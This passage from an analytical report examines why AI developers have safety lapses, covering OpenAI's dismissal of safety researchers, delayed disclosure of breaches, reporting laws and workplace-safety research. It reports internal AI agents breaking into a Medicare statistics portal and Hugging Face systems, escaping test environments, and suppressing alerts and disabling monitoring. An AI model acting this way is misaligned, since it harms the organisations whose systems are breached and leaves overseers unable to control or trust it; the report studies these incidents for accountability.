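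OpenAI's account is weakest on Wang. If she is right about what the company told her, OpenAI fired her over access that it later said was not a problem. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the access, but it has not said so. Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast 80,000 Hours, thinks the reasons were probably pretexts, because each researcher heard a different one at the same hour. That is suspicious, but it also fits a single investigation that found a different fault in each person. Balesni seems unsure. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he later wrote that part of him wished it had just been a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

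It also isn't clear that the three were whistleblowers. Twenty House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers" in a 29 October letter to Altman, quoted in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. But the researchers defend themselves by saying that talking to outsiders was part of their work. Korbak had been assigned to help METR, and Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for companies to avoid models that hide their reasoning.

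#### What their colleagues may conclude

The dismissals could silence other staff even if OpenAI was right about all three. Like outsiders, colleagues can't see the evidence. They know that people who worked with outside safety groups lost their jobs, and that the rules on such work were unclear. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was making up its policies on the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, so nobody could be sure where the limits were. If so, cautious employees will avoid anything they think might be forbidden.

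Korbak told the newspaper that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or speak to third parties. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in it being true. OpenAI says that staff argue about safety every day and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Some staff have certainly been outspoken. According to the researchers' letter, 394 employees signed a petition calling for slower AI development. But signing a petition with hundreds of others takes less courage than being the only person in a meeting to say that a test is inadequate.

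OpenAI could publish how many safety concerns staff raised in the three months before and after 1 October. If Stubben and Welch's results apply to OpenAI, a sharp fall would be a bad sign.

Silent staff would also weaken the embedded evaluators that Altman promised in September. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. He thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

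The condition reasonably keeps rumours out of Apollo's reports, but when someone skips a step and leaves no record, a colleague's word may be the only evidence. That colleague would have to trust the company not to work out who had talked, and Wang has said she worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors the truth.

### An unanswered proposal at Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, describes an experience closer to futility than to fear in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. The American defence department wanted AI companies to supply their models for any lawful use, which Turner thought would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight arrangements that Google could offer instead, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief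 executive.

Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees reviewed it first, and Turner never heard from the senior staff. A few weeks later Google signed a deal with the Pentagon. Turner learned of it from a Signal group, and says Google never announced it internally.

He doesn't report that Google punished him for any of this. He criticised the company's changing principles on an internal channel, and he persuaded Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to co-sign a court filing in support of Anthropic, which had refused similar terms. A law against retaliation would not have helped him. A rule requiring someone senior to answer a serious proposal before the company signs a contract might have helped, although the answer could still have been no.

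Turner's essay is one man's account of a policy dispute, and Google may have considered his ideas without telling him. The deal is also a doubtful example of a safety lapse. Google dropped the ban on weapons from its AI principles in February 2025, so the 2026 deal did not break that rule. Turner argues that it still appears to violate a separate pledge against autonomous weapons that DeepMind made in 2018. His colleagues may have concluded that speaking up achieves little, since he wrote 25 pages, reached the chief executive and got no reply.

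The OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring before July got a reply about the schedule. People who get no reply, or one that doesn't address their concern, may not raise concerns again.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

At the second step, managers who know about a failure have to decide whom to tell. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

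According to the newspaper's sources, the executives had two reasons: the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The first reason means OpenAI probably had no legal duty to announce the theft, since most American disclosure laws concern personal data. The second is harder to assess because the executives judged the hacker's identity without asking the agency best equipped to check it.

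This was not clearly non-disclosure by the definition used so far, because it's doubtful that OpenAI owed the public the information. The board did hear about it. But governments lacked a relevant fact while they were deciding how far to trust AI developers to guard their own technology.

After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, wrote to OpenAI's board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recalls that he disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. His case closely resembles the 2026 dismissals, but two disputed cases at one company don't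 establish a practice.

### The Medicare breach

A slow disclosure in Australia is more fully documented. On 18 June 2026, US time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

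The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the dates, given here in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
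| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | By about this date, the prime minister's office knows | 92 |

OpenAI failed to detect the breach for the first 54 days, so it had nothing to disclose. It found the breach while searching through billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because its security team knew what had happened while Services Australia was still unaware.

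When OpenAI did write, it used a public address for reporting security flaws, and its email described a "security vulnerability". The email disclosed the essential facts, that an OpenAI model had found the flaw and used it to read files, but it looked routine, and nobody at the agency opened it for almost 36 hours. The government did not inform the prime minister's office or its own AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email was sent. Structural secrecy can affect the people who receive a warning as well as those who send it.

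On 6 October Jason Kwon, who had signed some of the exit papers years earlier, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", which suggests it had been waiting until it knew more. He said the company would in future notify those affected immediately, was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and would support laws that made companies report such breaches.

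OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of realising that its agents were responsible, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. One difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, while nobody in the Australian government knew that anything had happened. OpenAI may also have been slower in August because it had many incidents to sort through at once. With only two cases we can't tell which explanation is right, but companies might well disclose sooner when they expect somebody else to find out.

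#### Eighty incidents

Critics think OpenAI made a habit of late disclosure. Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) point out in their Fortune commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that OpenAI announced its part in the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. They also cite an attack on a German-language wiki that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman responded to such complaints by saying that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. Google has also had test incidents that it did not disclose.

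Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents.

We can learn little from the share about how serious the hidden cases were. An agent that briefly reached a public web page might count the same as one that broke into a government server, and a sensible company could publish the serious cases and leave out the rest. Someone would need to read all 80 to judge their severity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has prevented this by refusing to give investigators details of every incident and sending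 them mostly public material and redacted messages.

No court has tested these claims, and at least one detail looks doubtful. The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company made the connection after an internal alert and then told Hugging Face. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singled out his company for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes him listing the reports OpenAI has published since July. Both sides could be right about disclosure, because OpenAI has published more about its failures than most companies do but may still have withheld most of them.

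### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mostly by General Motors, is the best-documented case of non-disclosure at a comparable firm. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

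The next day Cruise's staff met several regulators and city officials. They described the collision but did not mention the dragging. They planned to let the officials see it in the full video. In at least some of the meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and Cruise's staff still didn't say what it showed. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

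Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what had gone wrong. Its lawyers reviewed more than 200,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and published their report in January 2024. They found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with federal regulators. So the information had spread widely inside the company, and the failure was in disclosing it to regulators.

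The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They also thought Cruise's leaders had misunderstood their obligations to the government and the public. The leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports from the first hours that wrongly suggested Cruise's car had caused the accident, and the dragging did not fit the account they wanted to give. Several people prepared for the meetings, but nobody was clearly responsible for making sure that regulators understood what had happened.

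Quinn Emanuel did not conclude that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive the regulators. This helped Cruise, which was paying for the investigation. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission is a reason to trust the law firm's account of events more than its account of motives, though it doesn't prove that everyone at the meetings meant to mislead.

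Australian officials had to find the Medicare breach in a public inbox, and Californian officials had to find the dragging in a video, yet both companies could say they had supplied the information. A better test of disclosure is whether the recipient understood the worst fact by the end of the conversation.

### What the law requires

Federal rules required Cruise to report its crash. AI developers had no comparable duty until recently, and the new rules cover a narrow set of events.

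| Law | What developers must report | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | *Critical safety incidents*, to the state's emergency services office, within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Employees who work on such risks may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to managers, the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. |
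| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, to the state, within 72 hours | The act has no section on this. Staff rely on the state's general employment law. |
| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. | Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law covers people who report breaches of the act, including contractors. |

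The Medicare breach shows how narrowly California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the breach, nearly twice the law's limit, but the limit probably didn't apply. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. That may be partly why the attorney general's suit relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

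SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. That sounds like the kind of event the law was meant to cover. But OpenAI first judges whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, and a company that decides it hasn't will not send a report that others could dispute.

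When a developer does report an incident to California, the state keeps the report confidential and, starting in 2027, will publish only an anonymised annual summary. This may encourage companies to be frank, but customers and outside researchers won't learn which developer had which incident.

SB 53's protection for staff is also narrow, covering only employees whose job involves the risks of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers that someone skipped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The AI-specific protection doesn't cover a contractor's employee, such as someone at Irregular who noticed an open network. It also doesn't cover conversations with groups such as METR or Redwood, because outside researchers aren't on the statute's list of people to whom an employee may safely report.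 SB 53 would probably not have covered Korbak and Balesni even if they had been blowing the whistle to Greenblatt.

European law lets a wider range of people report, and it makes an employer prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. But it protects reports of breaches of EU rules, so someone worried about a danger that no rule mentions has weaker protection. It is also unclear how far the AI Act's duties apply to a research model that a company never releases, the kind that carried out most of the July attack.

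None of these laws does much about futility as a reason for silence. SB 53 comes closest, because it requires large developers to give anonymous reporters monthly updates on the investigation and to brief their directors every quarter. Turner would at least have received an answer under such a rule if his proposal had counted as a safety report.

#### The draft federal bill

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing people privately became public in autumn 2026. According to Wiblin, the bill would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and test results, get independent evaluations or report incidents. He thinks it would undo most of the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

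It would also let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model. The commerce secretary would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days. To persuade the court, the secretary would need detailed information about what was happening inside the company, and incident reports are one of the few ways a government gets it.

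Companies have a fair argument for one national rule. A developer that must report an incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours, under different definitions, may spend time with lawyers that it could spend on the incident. Whether outsiders would learn less under the bill depends on what federal duties replaced the state ones and whether a federal agency enforced them. Wiblin is a critic of the bill, and its terms may change. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate the means of shutting models down. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed this to communication.

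Anthropic publicly asks for regulation, so circulating the draft privately was an odd choice. Its staff had little chance to object before the draft leaked.

An American statute would not bind other governments. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. That law could require a developer to report the next breach of an Australian system, regardless of what Congress decides.

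## Which conditions matter most, and do they compound?

If a developer's leaders could fix only one thing this year, they would need to know whether the launch schedule, the confusion over who checks the test networks, the departures from the testing team, or the reviewers' lack of power does most to cause lapses. The studies described so far can't be used to rank these conditions because their measures, such as the odds that a drug approved before a deadline is later withdrawn and the fall in a bank's share price on a bad day, have no common unit. Psychologists who study accidents and misconduct usually report correlations, which allow at least a rough comparison.

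### What 0.2 and 0.4 mean

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two scores have no straight-line relationship. Suppose a researcher scores 200 teams on deadline pressure and on skipped steps, and both scores follow a bell curve. If the two were unrelated, about 50 of the 100 most pressured teams would be in the half that skipped more steps. With a correlation of 0.2, about 56 would be, and with 0.4, about 63. Even at 0.4, someone who guessed from pressure alone would put more than a third of the teams in the wrong half.

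Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. In *Rotten apples, bad barrels and sticky situations*, a review of research on workplace misconduct, Barends, Capezio and colleagues (2019) explain that a careful observer could notice a medium effect with the naked eye, while a small one shows up only on close examination.

Correlations tend to be small when the outcome is rare. Suppose half of all firms have weak oversight, and serious lapses happen at 3% of those firms and 1% of the others. Weak oversight then triples the risk, but the correlation is only 0.07. A condition can therefore be important even if its correlation with serious lapses is low.

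### Bad apples, bad cases and bad barrels

Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) pooled 136 samples, covering almost 44,000 employees and students, to find out what is associated with unethical choices. They compared features of the person ("bad apples"), the issue ("bad cases") and the organisation ("bad barrels").

In the summary by Barends and colleagues, none of the three factors (the person, the organisation and the issue itself) is clearly the strongest predictor of unethical choices. Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative personality, had a correlation of 0.27 with unethical choices. Such choices were slightly more common in organisations where people mainly looked after their own interests (0.14), and less common where people cared about one another (−0.29) or followed principles (−0.31). They were also less common when other people agreed more strongly that the act was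 wrong (−0.34).

This last result could matter a great deal at AI developers. Nearly everyone agrees that falsifying a drug trial is wrong, but people agree much less about how long to test a model, or whether testing a three-week-old version is enough. A tester who would never fake a result might accept an inadequate test because none of her colleagues thinks doing so is wrong.

Kish-Gephart's team also found that having a code of conduct made almost no difference, while enforcing one was linked to much better choices. A published safety framework may likewise be little guide to how a developer behaves unless someone enforces it. But much of this research measured what people said they would do, and many who say they would report wrongdoing don't report it.

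Barends and colleagues cite other analyses in which working conditions look about as important as personality. Harmful behaviour at work had a correlation of 0.38 with obstacles such as too little time or support, 0.38 with having a destructive boss, and 0.43 with narcissism. However, this behaviour included theft and sabotage, which hurt the employer, whereas people who skip a safety test to protect a launch usually think they are helping it. The review was also designed to include only studies with medium or large effects, so it provides little evidence about which conditions don't matter.

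The review includes a more relevant study, by Chen and colleagues (2016), of retail employees in China and Americans recruited online. Those who identified strongly with their organisation were more willing to act unethically on its behalf, especially when it was competing with another organisation. If the same is true at AI developers, the staff who believe most in the company's mission may be the most likely to excuse a lapse that keeps it ahead of competitors.

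### Safety climate, pressure and accidents

Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) pooled 90 studies of workplace safety. Safe behaviour correlated most strongly with whether workers knew how to work safely (0.61) and wanted to (0.57). The correlation was about 0.5 for safety climate, 0.31 for good leadership in general and 0.18 for conscientiousness.

The order was different for accidents and injuries. Conscientious individuals had fewer accidents (0.26), but an individual's opinion of the safety climate was only weakly related to accidents (0.14). The link with climate was much stronger (0.39) when researchers compared whole teams or sites by the climate their members shared. Averaging many people's answers cancels out individual quirks, which tends to produce larger correlations, so comparing the 0.39 for groups with the 0.26 for individuals doesn't show that organisations matter more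 than character.

Christian's team also looked at work pressure, which is close to production pressure as defined here. Individuals' sense of pressure correlated only weakly with unsafe behaviour (0.14). Pressure felt by a whole group had a correlation of 0.35 with unsafe behaviour (based on only three samples) and 0.33 with accidents. Pressure may do more damage when it comes from the organisation than when one person has too much to do, but averaging responses across a group could also explain some of the difference.

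The figures for individuals have another weakness, because workers supplied 92% of the safety measures that Christian's team compared with climate. Someone fed up with the company might rate both its safety climate and their own conduct poorly. In the group studies, 64% of the measures came from records or outside observers, which is a good reason to trust those results more.

Beus, Dhanani and McCord compared personality and climate in *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety*. Climate accounted for most of the variation in safe behaviour that the two explained, although personality made a separate contribution.

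Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011) pooled 203 samples with more than 186,000 people and divided working conditions into demands, which wear people out, and resources, which help them cope. A supportive environment, including leadership and safety climate, was the most important resource in every industry they examined, while the most important demand varied by industry. This suggests that findings about climate may carry over to AI developers better than findings about any particular demand.

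#### Do accidents cause the bad climate?

After a colleague is hurt, people may decide that the company never cared much about safety. A survey the following month would then find a poor safety climate and a recent injury, and a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the poor climate caused the injury.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies of injuries that happened before the climate survey from studies of injuries that happened after it. Earlier injuries correlated with a worse group climate at 0.29, and a worse climate correlated with later injuries at 0.24. Beus and colleagues consider the difference very small, and the two figures come from only 10 and 11 samples. Both directions are plausible, so injuries and a bad climate could each make the other worse. Some surveys also asked how dangerous the job was and counted the answer as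 part of the climate, which made the link with past injuries look stronger than it was.

The most reliable predictor was whether staff thought management was committed to safety. It had a correlation of 0.30 with later injuries, and was the only aspect of safety climate consistently linked to them across workplaces. Climate became a worse predictor as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, perhaps because the climate changed. A survey of OpenAI's staff from April 2026 would be far more useful than one from August, which would have recorded their reaction to the Hugging Face attack as well as any conditions that led to it.

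*How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites several meta-analyses as evidence that safety climate robustly predicts safety outcomes. That claim about prediction is fair, but the correlations don't show that a company can prevent accidents by improving its climate survey score.

| Condition or trait | Associated with | Size of correlation | Pooled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to safety | Fewer later injuries | 0.30 | Beus and colleagues |
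| Safety climate shared by a group | Fewer later injuries | 0.24 | Beus and colleagues |
| Safety climate shared by a group | Fewer accidents, before or after the survey | 0.39 | Christian and colleagues |
| Work pressure felt by a group | More accidents | 0.33 | Christian and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness | Fewer accidents | 0.26 | Christian and colleagues |
| Machiavellianism | More unethical choices | 0.27 | Kish-Gephart and colleagues |
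| Principled climate | Fewer unethical choices | 0.31 | Kish-Gephart and colleagues |

These figures are too close together, and measure too many different things, to support a strict ranking. Christian's team also treated work pressure as one part of safety climate, so the two aren't really separate conditions to rank. For example, staff learn what the company rewards partly from a launch date that nobody may move.

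Three of the four conditions are missing from the table. Researchers have pooled studies of turnover, but mostly with sales and productivity as the outcome. Researchers who studied bank risk officers and internal auditors reported their results in other units. On decentralised responsibility, Christian's team looked for studies of how well work groups communicated about safety with people outside the group, and found none. That gap is unfortunate because the leaders who restarted OpenAI's tests in July lacked this kind of communication.

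### When conditions combine

Michael Quinlan, an Australian researcher on workplace health and safety, developed a three-part model with Philip Bohle to explain why subcontractors and temporary workers are often at greater risk than permanent staff. *Pressure* from payment by the job or fear of losing the next contract leads people to rush and accept risks. *Disorganisation* includes inexperienced workers, poor training, and several employers on one site with nobody coordinating them. *Regulatory failure* occurs when laws written for permanent employees leave it unclear who is responsible, and inspectors can't keep track of the work.

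In this report's terms, disorganisation covers both turnover and decentralised responsibility, and regulatory failure is a kind of weak oversight. The test environments that Irregular ran for several AI developers fit both categories quite well. Several companies were involved in the tests, and no law clearly specified which of them had to check the network. Whether Irregular was under the first kind of pressure isn't publicly known.

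Conditions like these can combine in two ways. One may cause another, as when pressure to cut costs leads a builder to hire cheap temporary workers who are new to the site. Or each may make the other more harmful. Suppose a team misses a safety step in 5% of launches and a reviewer catches 80% of those mistakes, so 1% of launches go ahead with a step missing. If pressure doubles the team's mistakes to 10% of launches and weak oversight means the reviewer catches only 40% of them, 6% of launches go ahead with a step missing.

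| | Good oversight | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Little pressure | 1% | 3% |
| Heavy pressure | 2% | 6% |

Pressure alone adds one percentage point and weak oversight alone adds two. Together they produce an overall rate of 6%, rather than the 4% expected if the effects added up, because the weaker reviewer has twice as many mistakes to catch. If the deadline also rushed the reviewer, cutting the catch rate to 20%, the overall rate would be 8%.

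The arithmetic makes compounding plausible whenever one check backs up another, but compounding is very hard to confirm. Even a researcher who already knew the other three rates exactly would need to observe about 850 launches with both conditions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 6% from 4%. The leading AI developers combined have had far fewer major launches than that.

The best measured evidence of compounding comes from Caskey and Ozel's study of earnings targets, which found a stronger link between pressure and injuries where managers had less to lose from injuries. Wells Fargo had all four conditions, but we can't tell from a single bank whether their effects added up or multiplied. Conditions might also partly offset each other, since even managers in a hurry have little reason to evade a weak review.

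### Four mechanisms at once

Barkett and colleagues make the boldest claim about compounding at AI developers. Three of their four mechanisms are familiar: production pressure, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. The fourth is *false assurance from prior success*, treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. They don't include turnover.

They start from research on disasters, including a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They then use the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes to show how the four mechanisms work, and find all four at AI developers. On false assurance, they point out that when a model passes its tests and causes no visible trouble after release, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests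 were good. They conclude that AI developers are in a worse position than the earlier organisations because the developers are younger, their systems are harder to understand, and all four mechanisms operate at once.

Barkett and colleagues write that the mechanisms "appeared singly in the historical cases", but in the same paragraph they say that all three cases involved all four. If NASA and Boeing also had all four, then AI developers are not unusual in combining them, although they may still be unusually young and opaque. The paper also doesn't compare organisations with one, two or four mechanisms, so it can't show that the mechanisms compound. The review of 33 studies can't show this either, because it covered research that was already applying the idea of normalization.

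Barkett and colleagues acknowledge more serious limits than their confident opening suggests. They accept that safety researchers' departures and rewritten policies could equally show companies learning and adapting. They also note that an engineer can measure the erosion of a rubber seal, while it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is even a fault. AI developers also know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough while the structures stay the same, but admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

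They do propose a way to tell drift from learning. If companies are learning, their safety policies should change after new safety information, and their thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If companies are drifting, the policies should change after moves by competitors and become more permissive.

The revisions so far show signs of both drift and learning. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Jared Kaplan mentioned competitors, which suggests drift, while Holden Karnofsky said the old rule had put pressure on the company's findings, which suggests learning. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it relax its requirements in response to a rival's release, but it announced a rewrite in August 2026, a few weeks after a serious incident.

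A company can usually find a safety reason for a change it also wanted for commercial reasons, so researchers should judge whether each revision made the rules stricter before they read the company's explanation. The timing of a revision is also weak evidence of motive, because rivals release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release.

Barkett and colleagues also suggest comparing the accounts of former employees, and name Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. All three worked at OpenAI, so even complete agreement among them would be weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

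### Is it the people?

Financial advisers are a good group in which to test whether lapses depend more on careless or dishonest people than on the organisation, because American regulators publish advisers' disciplinary records and job histories. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. But the share of advisers with such a record also differed widely between firms. It was 7% overall and more than 15% at some of the largest firms.

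Misconduct seems to depend on the workplace as well as on the character of the people a firm hires. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) tried to separate the two by studying mergers, which gave advisers new colleagues they hadn't chosen. Advisers whose new colleagues had a history of misconduct became more likely to commit misconduct themselves.

Companies may also protect the people most likely to cause trouble. In experiments that Barends and colleagues describe, sales managers punished top sellers less severely than poor ones for the same unethical act, even when company policy prohibited the act and prescribed the punishment. An AI developer might likewise hesitate to discipline a brilliant engineer who skips reviews.

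The effect of a leader's character is harder to separate from that of structure, because a chief executive also sets deadlines and decides who reports to whom. If character were the main cause, an executive who changed companies should have similar lapses at the new one, and lapses should become less common at the old one even if its structure stayed the same. If structure were the main cause, the same problems should soon recur under the executive's successor.

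### Responsible people in an irresponsible company

The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how a company could take risks that nearly all of its staff would reject. Its starting point is that, for a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. Such a company would prefer a 10% chance of destroying the world to losing a fifth of its market share for certain.

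Decent employees might go along with this for several reasons, none of which requires a plot. The people who take the job may be those who underestimate the risk. Suppose the true chance that a launch does great harm is 10%, and applicants' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. If only those who put the risk below 5% take the job, the average estimate among the staff will be 2.5%, a quarter of the true figure, even if nobody lies. Employees who do see the danger may think objecting is pointless because they expect the company to replace them with someone who won't object. The facts that reveal the danger may also be spread across teams that rarely talk to each other.

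The essay presents these mechanisms as possibilities and doesn't measure them. Commenting on it, OpenAI employee leogao agrees that selective hiring is "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company. But leogao doubts that keeping information within separate teams affects how worried people are by much, and thinks most of those who left over extinction risk felt sidelined and chose to go. The comment seems to predate the dismissals of October 2026.

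Another commenter thinks it is at least as common for employees to believe the risk is worth taking because a less responsible company would otherwise get ahead. That might be true of one company, but staff at several rival developers believe it about their own, so some of them must be wrong.

The essay is a useful warning against judging a company by how thoughtful its employees seem. Researchers could test its argument by privately asking staff, and people who turned down a job there, how dangerous they think the next model is. If staff gave much lower estimates, selective hiring would be a good explanation for why they don't object. If their estimates were similar, fear or a sense of futility would be more likely. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition for slower development, which suggests that hiring has not screened out everyone who worries.

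### Accidents that no organisation can prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce accidents however well people run them. They are *complex*, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that failures spread before anyone can intervene. His leading example was Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators, faced with confusing and partly contradictory instruments, misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

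Barkett and colleagues instead emphasise that operators in the same accident had habitually dealt with small faults through informal workarounds, which nobody systematically reported or analysed. They reasonably regard this as complementary to Perrow's account, but if both explanations hold, the accident can't show which matters more.

Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant found that some organisations run such systems for years with remarkably few accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks, and a willingness to report mistakes and let the people closest to a problem act on it.

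Scott Sagan tested both views against the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

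Sagan concluded that Perrow's view fitted the record better, because in cases like this one a safety system had created the danger. Supporters of the high-reliability view can answer that they never claimed good organisation could remove all risk, and that the pilots never took off.

The July attack on Hugging Face fits only half of Perrow's theory. The system involved was complex, since nobody had planned for the agents' message board. But it was not very tightly coupled, because staff had seen the board about six weeks before the break-in and could have stopped the tests at any time. Perrow expected the kind of accident he described to be rare and thought most accidents had more ordinary causes. His theory may fit better once many agents work together quickly in systems that are hard to switch off.

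If Perrow is right about AI, developers with strong oversight and experienced staff should have about as many serious incidents as others with similar systems, and some incidents should begin in the safeguards themselves. A few developers should instead have far fewer serious incidents than the rest for years if the high-reliability researchers are right, even when outsiders count the incidents.

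### Are the models just more capable?

Barkett and colleagues want attention to shift from the power of AI models to the organisations that build them. But the simplest explanation for the incidents of 2026 may be that models became more capable. A model that can't find or exploit a weakness won't break into another company's systems, even if its testers leave the network open.

Suppose testers run 10,000 tests a year and accidentally leave 200 of them connected to the internet. Last year's model escapes in 1 of every 50 connected tests, and this year's in 1 of every 2. Escapes rise from 4 to 100, although the testers are no more careless. Until the stronger model arrives, these accidental connections cause so little visible harm that people have no reason to look for them.

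The timing supports this explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are organised differently, yet models from all four got out of tests at around the same time. A shared contractor accounts for some of these incidents, but the Hugging Face attack was separate.

Greater capability probably explains much of the rise in incidents, and organisational conditions explain more of what people did before and after them. Capability doesn't explain why executives turned down a request for more monitoring, or why OpenAI took weeks to tell Services Australia about a breach it had already documented. It also doesn't excuse the open networks, since the developers were running the tests because they expected the models to be better at hacking.

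Researchers could separate the effects of capability and organisational conditions by counting open networks instead of break-ins. Developers could check their records of old tests to see what share of the networks were open in 2024, 2025 and 2026. They could also run older models in sealed copies of the environments that newer ones escaped. If the share of open networks stayed the same and the older models failed to get out, capability would explain the increase in break-ins. If the share rose, or if some developers left networks open far more often than others with equally capable models, organisational conditions would be the better explanation.

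## Can the conditions be measured at an AI developer today?

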